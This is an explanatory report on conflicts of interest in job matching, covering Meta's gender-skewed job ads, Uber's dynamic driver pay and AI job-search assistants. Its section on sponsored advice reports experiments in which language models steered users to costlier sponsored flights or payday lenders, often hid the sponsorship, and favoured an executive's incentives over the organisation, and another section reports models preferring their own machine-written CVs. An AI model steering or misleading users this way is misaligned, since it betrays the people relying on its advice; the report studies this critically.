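The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights nevertheless relied on the research when it ruled on 18 February 2025 that the Irish subsidiary of Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute found that the research created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The institute added that Meta has a duty to monitor how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes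 and to counteract them, and that the company hadn't shown it was doing so.

The ruling therefore rests partly on Meta's failure to provide a better explanation, and it doesn't establish exactly how the skew arose. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* gives the most likely explanation, that the system learns from users' clicks and can reinforce stereotypes if nobody checks it. Meta acknowledged that gender can be one of the system's inputs.

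Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the complainants, the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı that the research had also found that some age groups saw certain ads more than others (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). The institute did not find age discrimination, she said, and Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

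France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar decision on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system treated users differently by gender and that this was indirect discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog recommended changes within three months. Meta disagreed with the finding and told reporters it was "assessing its options", according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. In October 2026, Anadolu Ajansı mentioned the deadline but no resulting change to the algorithm.

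After settling lawsuits in the United States, Facebook removed one way for employers to express a preference by stopping advertisers there from targeting job ads by age, gender or postcode. It later extended the change to Canada and the European Union. Global Witness hadn't targeted its ads by gender, so such a ban would not have prevented the skew it found.

### What a comparison between men and women leaves out

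These audits provide evidence that something besides workers' wishes and qualifications affected which jobs they saw. On Facebook, the most likely cause is the platform's own pursuit of clicks. On the Chinese boards, it is less clear who benefited. A board might show women more jobs with flexible hours because of recruiters' preferences, predictions of what women want, or both. Only passing on recruiters' preferences clearly puts the employer's preferences ahead of the worker's, and Zhang and Kuhn have the weakest evidence for that explanation.

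However, a job board can treat men and women equally and still have a serious principal conflict. If the nursing home's bid puts its night job first for both men and women, this kind of audit finds no gap. LinkedIn's good result in the advertising audit has the same limitation, because men and women could see the ads in equal proportions while better free listings appeared further down the page.

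In the Chinese audit, 87.6% of the recommendations were jobs shown to both the man and the woman in a pair, and these jobs add nothing to the measured gaps between men and women. If each of them had paid 10% less than a better match that the board left out, the measured pay gaps would have barely changed. Jobs that only one member of a pair saw paid less than the shared jobs, whether that member was the man or the woman. This may be simply because the shared jobs were the strongest matches. The 1.5% pay gap does not measure this difference, because it is common to men and women.

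Zhang and Kuhn also reported how well the recommended jobs suited the workers, apart from gender differences. The worker met the job's education and experience requirements in about 90% of cases. About 84% of the recommended jobs posted pay above the lowest wage the worker wanted. Average posted pay was about 206,000 yuan a year, roughly 45% more than the fictitious workers' average current wage.

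These figures suggest that the boards weren't filling the lists with obviously unsuitable or badly paid work. They are a limited test of drift, though, because they don't show which better jobs were open at the time. Posted pay may also differ from what an employer offers. Employers already pay to post on these boards, so testing the effect of money would require knowing which employers, if any, had paid extra for prominence.

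In 2026, Forster and colleagues proposed two tests. The first would link groups of skills to advertised salaries to find out whether a matching system steers some groups of people toward poorer opportunities. The second would swap the gendered words in interview transcripts and check whether the software still extracts the same skills. Although the first test includes pay, both compare how the software treats different groups.

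## Uber drivers' pay and job offers after dynamic pricing

The job-board audits compared men's and women's lists at the same moment, so they couldn't detect a change that affected everybody. Comparing a platform with its own past can reveal such a change. In 2023 the ride-hailing company Uber stopped using a fixed formula to pay its British drivers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured how drivers' pay, their waiting time and Uber's share of fares changed afterwards.

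### One offer at a time

Uber dispatches work to drivers rather than recommending it. A driver gets one offer at a time and must accept or decline it without seeing the alternatives, whereas a care assistant using a job board can skip a night job at a nursing home and look at the next vacancy. Drivers who decline go back to waiting, without knowing when the next offer will come or what it will pay.

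Uber decides what the passenger pays, what the driver earns and which driver gets the trip, whereas on a job board the employer decides the wage and the platform decides who sees the job.

A fixed commission used to tie the driver's interests to Uber's. Uber took 20% of the fare at first and later 25%. At the 25% rate, if a passenger paid £4 more, the driver got £3 and Uber got £1. In February 2023 Uber announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had apparently reached the whole country. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary independently. Both depend on the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the chance that either side will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

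Uber keeps the difference between the passenger's fare and the driver's pay, so for any given fare, it gains every pound it cuts from the driver's pay. This direct principal conflict is hard for drivers to see because Uber removed passengers' fares from the weekly earnings reports and bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

### How drivers pooled their records

Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to request their records from Uber. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files. No trip number linked the payments to the journeys, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. They also removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code.

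The pooled records covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers attended a workshop that helped decide what to measure. Several suspected Uber was taking more than 25%, and others wanted to know why they were waiting longer between trips.

These records come from Uber's own systems and cover the same drivers for years. Chicago publishes trip data for the whole city, but researchers can't tell which trips belong to the same driver, so they can't observe anyone's daily earnings (*Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns*, 2025).

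Getting such records can be difficult. Brahim Ben Ali, a former driver from near Lille, says in Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that Uber refused his requests or met them only in part. The drivers' union ADCU says that, in a separate case about automated dismissals, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give drivers the explanation that an earlier ruling required.

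### Hourly pay and waiting time

Drivers' hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. Uber counts the time a driver spends travelling to a passenger or carrying one. A British employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and available, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. The table compares the year before dynamic pricing with the year after, with pay adjusted for inflation. Neither measure of hourly pay deducts fuel, insurance or vehicle maintenance.

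| Hours counted | Average hourly pay before | Average hourly pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time travelling to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The two rows differ because of waiting. Dividing one measure by the other implies that drivers were busy for about 60% of their available time before the change and 53% after it. On that basis, extra waiting accounts for roughly four-fifths of the fall in pay per available hour, and lower pay for busy time accounts for the rest. The calculation is rough, and it implies a larger increase in waiting than the increase of just over an hour a week since 2022 that Binns and colleagues report. They also found that in most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

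Drivers who joined after the change earned more than the others, which raised the later averages. The researchers therefore looked separately at 114 drivers with records for the whole two years. Average hourly pay in this group fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 drivers worse off and 21 better off. The paper describes this as a larger drop than in the full sample, although pay fell by £1.45 an hour in this group and £3.14 in the full sample. Probably only the full-sample figures are adjusted for inflation.

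### Uber's share of the fare

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25% after the change, but its median share rose to 29%. On some trips the company kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Only 46% of drivers still averaged at least 75% of the fare.

Uber's income per hour of driving, after drivers' pay but before its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70, even though its average share of fares stayed stable. Binns and colleagues explain this by showing that Uber took larger shares of more expensive trips. For example, if Uber keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £15.50 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 31%.

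The 38% increase is less certain than the rise in the median. It compares the period from January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, with the period from March 2023 to October 2024. The records for the year in between don't include what passengers paid. The paper doesn't mention adjusting these figures for inflation, so part of the increase may reflect higher prices.

### Whether pay became unpredictable

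Drivers complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict pay from more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day, using one year's trips, and tested it on trips from later years. The model would score 1 if its predictions were perfect, 0 if they were no better than guessing the average, and below 0 if they were worse than that.

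A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but a model trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that the knowledge drivers had built up over the years might no longer help them.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A score of −54 means the model's squared errors were 55 times as large as those from guessing the average. Errors that large suggest the model failed because a variable in the data had changed, and Uber did change how it recorded some payments in February 2022. The paper describes predictions from older data as consistently poor, but in its results a model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023 data, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024 data.

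Predictions of pay also quickly became accurate again. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 data, as good as in any earlier year. Drivers may have found their pay confusing while they adjusted to the new rules, but the rules seem to have been fairly consistent. The test covers only the pay for a given trip, so it doesn't measure whether drivers found it harder to predict when the next offer would come.

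### Did dynamic pricing cause the fall in pay?

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. The number of drivers matters especially because most of the fall in pay came from waiting, which increases under any pay formula when more drivers compete for the same passengers. Drivers at the workshop blamed a recruitment drive, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road.

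If they are right, much of the fall would have happened under the old formula too. It would still be a principal conflict, because Uber doesn't pay for waiting time. Extra drivers cost it little and help passengers get a car quickly, but each driver earns less. More competition also makes a low offer harder to refuse. But the effects of recruitment and pricing are hard to separate, because higher fares can also increase drivers' waiting time by putting passengers off.

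Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a website recruiting drivers for a lawsuit, dates the start of the alleged harm to 2020, when Uber began fixing a price before each trip. It dates variable commissions in the UK to 2022. If that is correct, the Oxford study's "before" year already included part of the change, so the study may understate the effect.

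The sample could bias the result in the other direction. The 258 drivers studied, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, had all signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices. Following the same people over time controls for any lasting differences between them and other drivers. However, the study used records that Uber supplied between October 2023 and December 2024, and drivers whose pay had recently fallen may have been keener to request theirs.

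A comparison group would have helped account for the other changes. Dynamic pricing reached London before some other parts of the country, so in principle the researchers could have compared London drivers with drivers still on the old formula. If pay had fallen by 14% in London and 10% elsewhere, the new pricing could explain only about four percentage points of London's drop. But Uber didn't announce when each region switched, and most of the drivers in the sample worked in London.

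### Uber's reply

An Uber spokesperson responded in June 2025, "We do not recognise the figures in this report." According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), the company said its UK drivers had taken home more than £1 billion between January and March, up on the year before. It added that drivers have total flexibility over when they work and receive a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber got from their trips.

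None of this contradicts the study. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer hours. A weekly breakdown doesn't show drivers which trips Uber took the most from. The study found, as Uber had already told the BBC, that Uber's average share had been stable for years. In the same TaxiPoint article, Binns repeated the finding that Uber's share rises with the fare but didn't address the company's points.

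A similar argument in the United States depends largely on how Uber's share of fares is defined. Newser reports that a Columbia University study led by Len Sherman found that this share rose from 32% to 42% between the introduction of upfront pricing in 2022 and late 2024. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) puts the company's American share at around 20% after adjusting for insurance. It also lists seven states where insurance made up between 14% and 31% of the average fare, which could account for most of the gap.

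### Is pay tailored to what each driver will accept?

The legal scholar Veena Dubal, whom Binns and colleagues quote, calls the new way of paying drivers "algorithmic gamblification". She argues that companies use data collected on the job to change the basic terms of pay, which makes it harder to earn a stable living or get ahead through work. Drivers keep betting that the next offer will be worth taking, while the company knows far more about the odds than they do.

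Pay can vary from trip to trip without being tailored to individual drivers. In an invented example of how tailoring could work, a passenger pays £20, and Uber can offer £12 or £15 to driver A, who needs money urgently, or to driver B, who doesn't. Uber's expected income from an offer is the amount it would keep multiplied by the chance that the driver accepts, much as LinkedIn's auction multiplies an employer's bid by the chance of a click.

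| Offer | Chance A accepts | Uber's expected income from A | Chance B accepts | Uber's expected income from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £12 | 90% | £7.20 | 30% | £2.40 |
| £15 | 95% | £4.75 | 90% | £4.50 |

Uber would earn most by offering driver A £12 and driver B £15 for the same journey. To learn how likely each driver is to accept a given amount, it would have to watch how they respond to different offers. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, believes that dynamic pay does this by "continually probing what rates workers will accept".

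The best evidence that Uber wants to treat drivers individually is its chief executive's statement to investors in February 2024 that the company would focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", using drivers' preferences and behaviour. That could mean paying less to drivers who will accept less, or sending long trips to drivers who like them, which would help those drivers. Sherman says Uber's model lets it pinpoint drivers who will accept less, but that is a claim about what the company could do.

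In the Oxford data, drivers whose pay rose after dynamic pricing had previously earned about as much as drivers whose pay fell. The researchers sorted drivers by whether their pay rose or fell, so the two groups would have diverged even if Uber had not treated drivers individually. Drivers who did better also tended to accept slightly more offers. Tailoring pay to individuals might be expected to have the opposite effect, by penalizing drivers who accept readily, but those drivers also spend less time waiting, which could raise their pay.

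The prediction tests provide some evidence against heavy tailoring of pay to individual drivers. If Uber had begun paying drivers very different amounts for similar trips, a model based mainly on the trips should have become less accurate, but accuracy did not fall. Models trained and tested within the same year scored 0.86 in 2022, before the change, and 0.86 and 0.89 in the two years after it. Because distance and duration explain so much of a trip's pay, the tests could easily fail to detect differences of a few percent between drivers. They would also fail to detect a system that paid everyone the same for a given trip but sent the worst trips to the least selective drivers.

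It is plausible but unproven that Uber tailors pay to individual drivers. Consumer Reports (2026) had volunteers price the same routes at roughly the same times and compared riders' receipts with drivers'. In response, Uber denied personalising prices to individuals, but its more specific denial, about behavioural data, mentioned only what riders pay. Uber also objected that the drivers were only a few feet from the riders, and that drivers earn less when the pickup is closer. Nobody appears to have published the more direct test of offering the same trip to different drivers from the same starting point.

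### The Amsterdam lawsuit

In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange International demanded that Uber stop using dynamic pay, according to ETUC's *Invitation : Online workshop* (2025). The organisation filed a collective action in Amsterdam in September 2026 on behalf of drivers in seven countries, mainly those in the UK and the Netherlands, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026). The claim relies on data protection law rather than the EU's newer Platform Work Directive. It alleges that Uber's systems for setting pay and allocating work make automated decisions that significantly affect drivers, in breach of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

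The claimants commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that Oxera found affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and that their hourly pay had fallen by £3.44 in real terms. Oxera put the loss in the Netherlands at €7,500 a year since 2022. The British hourly figure is close to the Oxford study's £3.14, but the two cover different periods. Worker Info Exchange's sister organisation and the lawsuit's funder also have a financial interest in showing large losses. The funder can take up to 25% of drivers' compensation if the claim succeeds.

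A recent Dutch decision shows that Article 22 can apply to Uber, though it concerned dismissals rather than pay. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company almost €825 million for automatically suspending or removing drivers between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Losing an account cuts off all of a driver's income from Uber, while one low offer costs the driver a few pounds, so the claimants may have to show that many small pricing decisions add up to a significant effect.

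They also want the court to make Uber show how it calculates pay. That could reveal whether a driver's record of accepting and declining offers affects the next offer, which the records drivers have obtained so far don't show.

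## AI job-search assistants and services the worker pays for

A job seeker can now hand her search to an AI assistant that could, in principle, read and compare millions of vacancies. Recruiters have assistants too. A company decides what each assistant looks for, which jobs or people it can find, and who pays for it, so these assistants can have the same principal conflicts as job boards.

### Assistants for recruiters and for workers

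At the end of September 2026, LinkedIn announced Hiring Assistant 2, an AI agent for recruiters that remembers how each recruiter hires. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot*, quotes the company's example of a recruiter who asks for a product manager. The old version returned product managers, while the new one looks for a product manager near the office with mid-level experience in retail, because the recruiter has hired people like that before.

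These are the recruiter's revealed preferences. If a nursing home has mostly hired people who had already worked nights, the AI assistant may keep finding such people without anyone asking for them, and the care assistant, who has only worked days, may never appear in its results.

LinkedIn says that more than 20,000 companies use its hiring agents, and that recruiters with the assistant find qualified candidates while reviewing 83% fewer profiles. A recruiter who used to open 100 profiles would now open 17, so the order in which the assistant ranks candidates matters more. LinkedIn also reports that applicants rated as top matches are 2.6 times as likely to get an interview as lower-rated ones. This may be because the ratings are good or only because recruiters follow them.

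HiringCafe, a job search engine, launched an agent for workers in the same week. A worker uploads her CV, and the agent searches about 5.7 million vacancies taken from employers' career pages and alerts her to new ones. HiringCafe charges workers nothing, and in its announcement it mentions no income besides $6.8 million from investors. Without advertisers, the agent has no bids to weigh against how relevant a job is to the worker. But investors will eventually want revenue, and if it comes from employers, HiringCafe will face the same conflict as the older job boards.

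Its co-founder Hamed Nilforoshan says those boards show only "the 20% of jobs that companies pay to promote". Elsewhere, the announcement cites estimates that the boards host about 20% of all open jobs, which is a different claim. LinkedIn and Indeed also show free listings, though Indeed now limits them.

Indeed runs one AI assistant for job seekers and another for employers. HR Brew (2025) reported that Career Scout, released in September 2025, suggests roles and listings that fit a worker's profile, helps with application documents and runs practice interviews. According to Indeed, Talent Scout lists applicants who match an employer's criteria and suggests other people to invite. A human adviser who both coached an applicant and drew up the employer's shortlist would have an obvious conflict of interest.

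| Assistant | Works for | Who pays | Preferences it uses | What it can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn Hiring Assistant 2 | Recruiters | Employers | The recruiter's requirements and past hires | Find and rate candidates, run prescreening |
| Indeed Talent Scout | Employers | Employers | The employer's criteria | List matching applicants and profiles |
| Indeed Career Scout | Workers | Indeed, which earns its money from employers | The worker's profile | Suggest roles and listings |
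| HiringCafe's agent | Workers | Investors, so far | The worker's CV | Search continuously and send alerts |

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has promised a jobs platform that would match employers with workers who have AI skills. A spokesperson said it could be ready by mid-2026, according to Fortune (2025). In December 2025 OpenAI still described the platform as upcoming, with Indeed and the freelance marketplace Upwork as partners, and it doesn't appear to have launched since.

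People can search Indeed's listings inside ChatGPT. By April 2026 the Indeed app in ChatGPT covered more than 50 countries and could use a worker's saved preferences and work history, according to FutureFive Australia's *Indeed launches job search app in ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). Workers still complete their applications mainly on Indeed. An assistant that gets its vacancies from Indeed also misses the ones Indeed doesn't have, so it can't show a worker the clinic's job if the clinic's free listing has expired.

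A few services also apply on the worker's behalf. Adzuna, a job search engine, offers an agent called ApplyIQ that sends applications automatically, within what the company calls strict limits. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment AI, cites Indeed's 2026 announcement of a test of a feature called Apply for Me.

### Experiments with sponsored advice

A company can tilt an assistant's advice through its system prompt, without changing a ranking formula. These assistants run on language models, and the system prompt is a set of instructions that the company gives the model and that users normally don't see. Adding a sentence about sponsors may be enough to tilt the advice.

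*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23 models with a flight-booking task. The system prompt encouraged but didn't require the model to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The user asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheaper one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. When the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored one 88% of the time. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, but when models brought up the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

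The models also treated richer and poorer users differently. They recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users 64% of the time and to disadvantaged users 49% of the time. To separate the reasons, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the commission, and fitted this equation to the models' choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ.

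Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The β term measures the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth. Paying $1,200 instead of $600 takes 30% of the wealth of someone with $2,000, but 0.3% for someone with $200,000. The γ term measures the company's commission, and α is the model's tendency to favor the sponsored flight regardless of the extra cost or the commission.

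Most models responded to the cost to the user, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. Almost all already favored the sponsor moderately to strongly, which may have left little room for the commission to matter. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average.

The coefficients β and γ play roughly the same role as LinkedIn's seeker weight, but nobody chose them. They result from training and the wording of the prompt, and even the booking company could learn their values only by running a test like this one.

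Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest doesn't reliably reduce sponsored recommendations. When Wu and colleagues added this instruction, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, with extended reasoning off, recommended it much less often even when told to favour the company.

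In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on two of the original models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two GPT models 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% for the open-weight models and zero for the GPT models.

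The results were worse in the payday-loan test, where the system prompt instructed the model to promote payday lenders and the user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned a lender or a payday loan in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96%. The count included warnings against payday loans, but a check of 30 answers suggested such warnings were rare.

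Figures like these depend heavily on technical details. In an early version of the flight test, Maier and colleagues set the grading model's output limit too low for it to finish its answers, and they measured a rate of 4.7%, whereas the original results implied about 65%.

None of these tests used jobs, and laboratories have since released newer models. The results show that a light nudge from the company can override a user's clear interest, but not how often this would happen with job advice. The flights differed mainly in price, so it was easy to see which was worse for the user. The nursing home's night job and the clinic's day job differ in several ways, and a model could write something true and flattering about either. The company's own testing may not reveal the problem. *TourMart* (2026) points out that when a travel assistant's message steers a customer to a worse option with a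 higher commission, it can raise bookings just as a better match would.

A table comparing both jobs would probably help the care assistant, because she would see the shifts side by side. In the flight tests, the model always had both options. But if an AI assistant's search never returns the clinic's listing, the table will leave that job out, even if it compares the others neutrally.

A recruiter's AI assistant may face a conflict between the recruiter's interests and the employer's. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models on business advice and found that their recommendations tended to favour the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, even at the organisation's expense. Nobody seems to have tested this in recruitment, but an assistant might similarly give a recruiter with a monthly target for filled posts a shortlist of people who will accept quickly,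 when the employer would prefer somebody who will stay.

### Models that prefer machine-written CVs

Some biases in hiring software benefit neither the worker nor the employer. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 CVs written by people before generative AI became common. They had seven language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write new versions, then asked models to choose between versions.

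Most models strongly favoured their own version over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. On the study's measure, the bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs. If a human-written CV had a 10% chance, one written with the employer's model would have a chance of about 12% to 16%. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

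The employer loses too, because it may interview a weaker candidate whose CV happens to suit the software. Xu and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because a model can recognise its own writing. Telling the model to ignore a CV's origin, or combining its votes with those of smaller models, cut the bias by 17% to 63%.

The evidence that models prefer AI-written text to human text is stronger than the evidence that they prefer their own text to that of other models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured CVs it had written over those written by Llama 3.3, by 69%, and GPT-4o, by 28%. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which both strongly preferred their own text to human text, showed no consistent preference for it over text from other models. A worker may therefore get much of the advantage from any good model, without guessing which one the employer uses.

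A platform could still turn this into a commercial advantage. Indeed helps workers with their application documents and lists matching applicants for employers. If the same model did both, people who wrote their CVs with Indeed's help might do better on Indeed than those who didn't. The study didn't test any platform's products, so this is only a possibility.

### Whether payment by the worker removes the conflict

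If employers' payments cause the conflict, one remedy is for the worker to pay instead. JobLeads (2026), a Hamburg company that has earned its revenue from job seekers since 2007, argues for this in a press release. It says that candidates on most job platforms are "the inventory, not the customer", and that the software learns to identify the candidates paying employers want. When candidates pay, JobLeads argues, the service has a reason to look for a job that pays 20% more or carries a senior title, even if a keyword filter would have ruled the candidate out.

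This is a seller's claim about its own product, and the release gives no figures on how many subscribers find work, how quickly or at what pay. The seller is plainly right that a service paid nothing by employers has no employer bids to factor into its scores. But JobLeads also relies on a network of more than 40,000 headhunters, whom employers normally pay, so employers' interests may still influence the service through them.

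A subscription also creates a conflict because a worker who finds a job stops paying. Suppose that each month a share *h* of subscribers find work and cancel, and a share *q* give up and cancel. The average subscription then lasts 1/(*h* + *q*) months. If *h* is 20% and *q* is 10%, the average subscription lasts 3.3 months and brings in €100 at €30 a month. If a better matching system raises *h* to 25%, the average falls to 2.9 months and €86 in revenue.

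| Subscribers who find work each month | Subscribers who give up each month | Average income per subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | €100 |
| 25% | 10% | €86 |
| 25% | 5% | €100 |

The better service earns 14% less from each subscriber and needs about 17% more new subscribers to make up for it. It may well get them through recommendations, and it may also lose fewer people to frustration, which in the last row makes up for all the lost revenue. So the company has no reason to offer a useless service, but it gains more from signs of progress than from job offers, because a steady supply of promising alerts keeps people subscribed.

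Charging workers only when they get a job would reverse that incentive. But they would then be paying for access to employment, which the ILO's ban on charging workers is meant to prevent.

Payment also excludes people who can't afford it, and many of those who most need a job are short of money. Job-search assistants may come to offer them a free version with advertising, as ChatGPT has done. When OpenAI introduced advertising in February 2026, users could avoid it by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). The same paper notes that advertising can make part of a model's ability useless to the user, for example when a sponsored comparison favours a product that suits her less well. A more capable model can also make the advertising more valuable, because it can infer more accurately what the user wants.

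If job assistants adopt such plans, the conflict would remain mainly for people who can't afford to avoid it. An employed manager could pay for undistorted advice, for example, while an unemployed care assistant would get sponsored advice.

### When everybody's assistant applies

A worker's assistant can serve her well and still make things worse for other workers. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, found that applications per job rose by 111% between 2022 and 2025 while the number of recruiters fell by 56% (Fore, 2026, *Indeed CEO says the job market is stuck in a ‘vicious cycle’*). If the number of jobs had stayed the same, each recruiter would have nearly five times as many applications to read. AI is only part of the explanation, because hiring has also slowed.

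Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, calls the result the "AI doom loop". As the number of applications grows, each one is less likely to succeed. Workers respond by sending more, because anyone who held back alone would be at a disadvantage, and employers respond by filtering more applications automatically.

Indeed says that almost 75% of job seekers never hear back after applying and that AI tools for mass applications are already making the problem worse. Its test of Apply for Me is hard to reconcile with this criticism, unless the feature is much more selective than those tools.

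Automatic applications also damage the data that recommenders learn from. If an agent sends forty applications overnight, they reflect its maker's criteria for a match rather than the worker's opinion of each job. A recommender trained on these applications as the worker's revealed preferences would be learning from another recommender's output.

### Paying for a badge or a place at the top

One response to the flood of applications is to make workers pay a little to show that they are serious. Prasanna Parasurama, Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Diego Urraca tested this in two experiments on online labour markets. LaMontagne describes the experiments in *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?*, written for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

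LaMontagne describes a platform where workers bid with the platform's coins to boost their applications into one of three places at the top of an employer's list. Some employers, chosen at random, saw a label on the boosted applications, and others didn't. Boosting raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 40.8%. The position at the top accounted for about four-fifths of that increase and the label for the rest.

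Workers boosted only 17–18% of their applications, and those who did were already more active and more sought after. Employers who saw the labels were also more likely to rehire the same person later, which suggests that the labels carried accurate information. However, only three applicants can be at the top, so whatever one of them gains from that position comes largely at the expense of people further down. As with paid job listings, payment changes the order of the list, but here the worker pays and the employer reads it.

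The second experiment avoided this problem. The platform had long let freelancers state their availability for free, and 88.6% of them claimed to be available for 30 or more hours a week, however busy they were. The researchers let workers in some technical fields rent an "Available Now" badge for about $0.30 a week. The badge did not affect search rankings, and only a random group of employers could see it.

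The experiment covered 84,425 employers and 243,126 workers over ten weeks. Employers who could see the badge signed about 2.6% more contracts than employers who couldn't. Renting the badge raised a worker's chance of an invitation by roughly 4.8% each time an employer saw them. Some of the extra contracts may have gone to workers whom the other employers would otherwise have hired, since both groups were hiring from the same pool.

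Two years later, badge renters were getting about 50% more invitations than other workers. This is weak evidence that the badge itself helped, because the renters were already doing better before the experiment began.

Small payments worked well in both experiments, but as a way for workers to tell employers something. Neither experiment tested whether a service ranks jobs more faithfully when the worker pays for it. The signal also seems to depend more on scarcity than on money. Greenhouse has piloted a feature that gives each candidate a limited number of "dream job" flags, which people with no savings can use as well as anyone else.

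### A duty of loyalty to the worker

Another approach keeps the payments but puts a duty on the company. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre and colleagues call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises and discloses conflicts of interest and puts users first. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) builds on the law of fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must put someone else's interests before their own. It proposes that designers identify a system's principals, work out what is in their best interests, and build the system to serve those interests with loyalty and care.

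*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) attributes the conflict to the developer's position. A developer profits when users stay engaged, and it also controls the training, memory and other features that affect them. A duty of loyalty would forbid it to let the profit from engagement shape those features in ways that put its own interests above the user's. Correcting one bad behaviour isn't enough, because the developer makes its next decision under the same conflict.

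On this account, a conflict of interest breaches the duty whether or not it causes harm. That would matter a great deal for job assistants, because outsiders can rarely prove that a worker missed a better job. Outsiders would only have to show that the company let its own income influence the advice. The duty would also be hard to meet, because an assistant would probably breach it by giving paid listings any advantage over better free ones. A company that depends on employers' fees would therefore have to separate the assistant from the rest of its business or find other income.

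Companies may answer that nobody can guarantee the loyalty of software this complex. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an opinion piece, argues that this would be a reason not to release such agents, rather than a reason not to regulate them. The flight experiments support both sides a little. Some models kept favouring sponsors after being told to serve only the customer, so that instruction doesn't guarantee loyalty. But somebody had put the sponsors in the prompt, and a company can comply with that part of the duty by leaving them out.

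A harder objection is that loyalty to workers doesn't settle conflicts among them. An assistant with millions of users will always be advising people who want the same job, and it can't avoid the conflict as a lawyer can, by turning away a client whose opponent she already represents.

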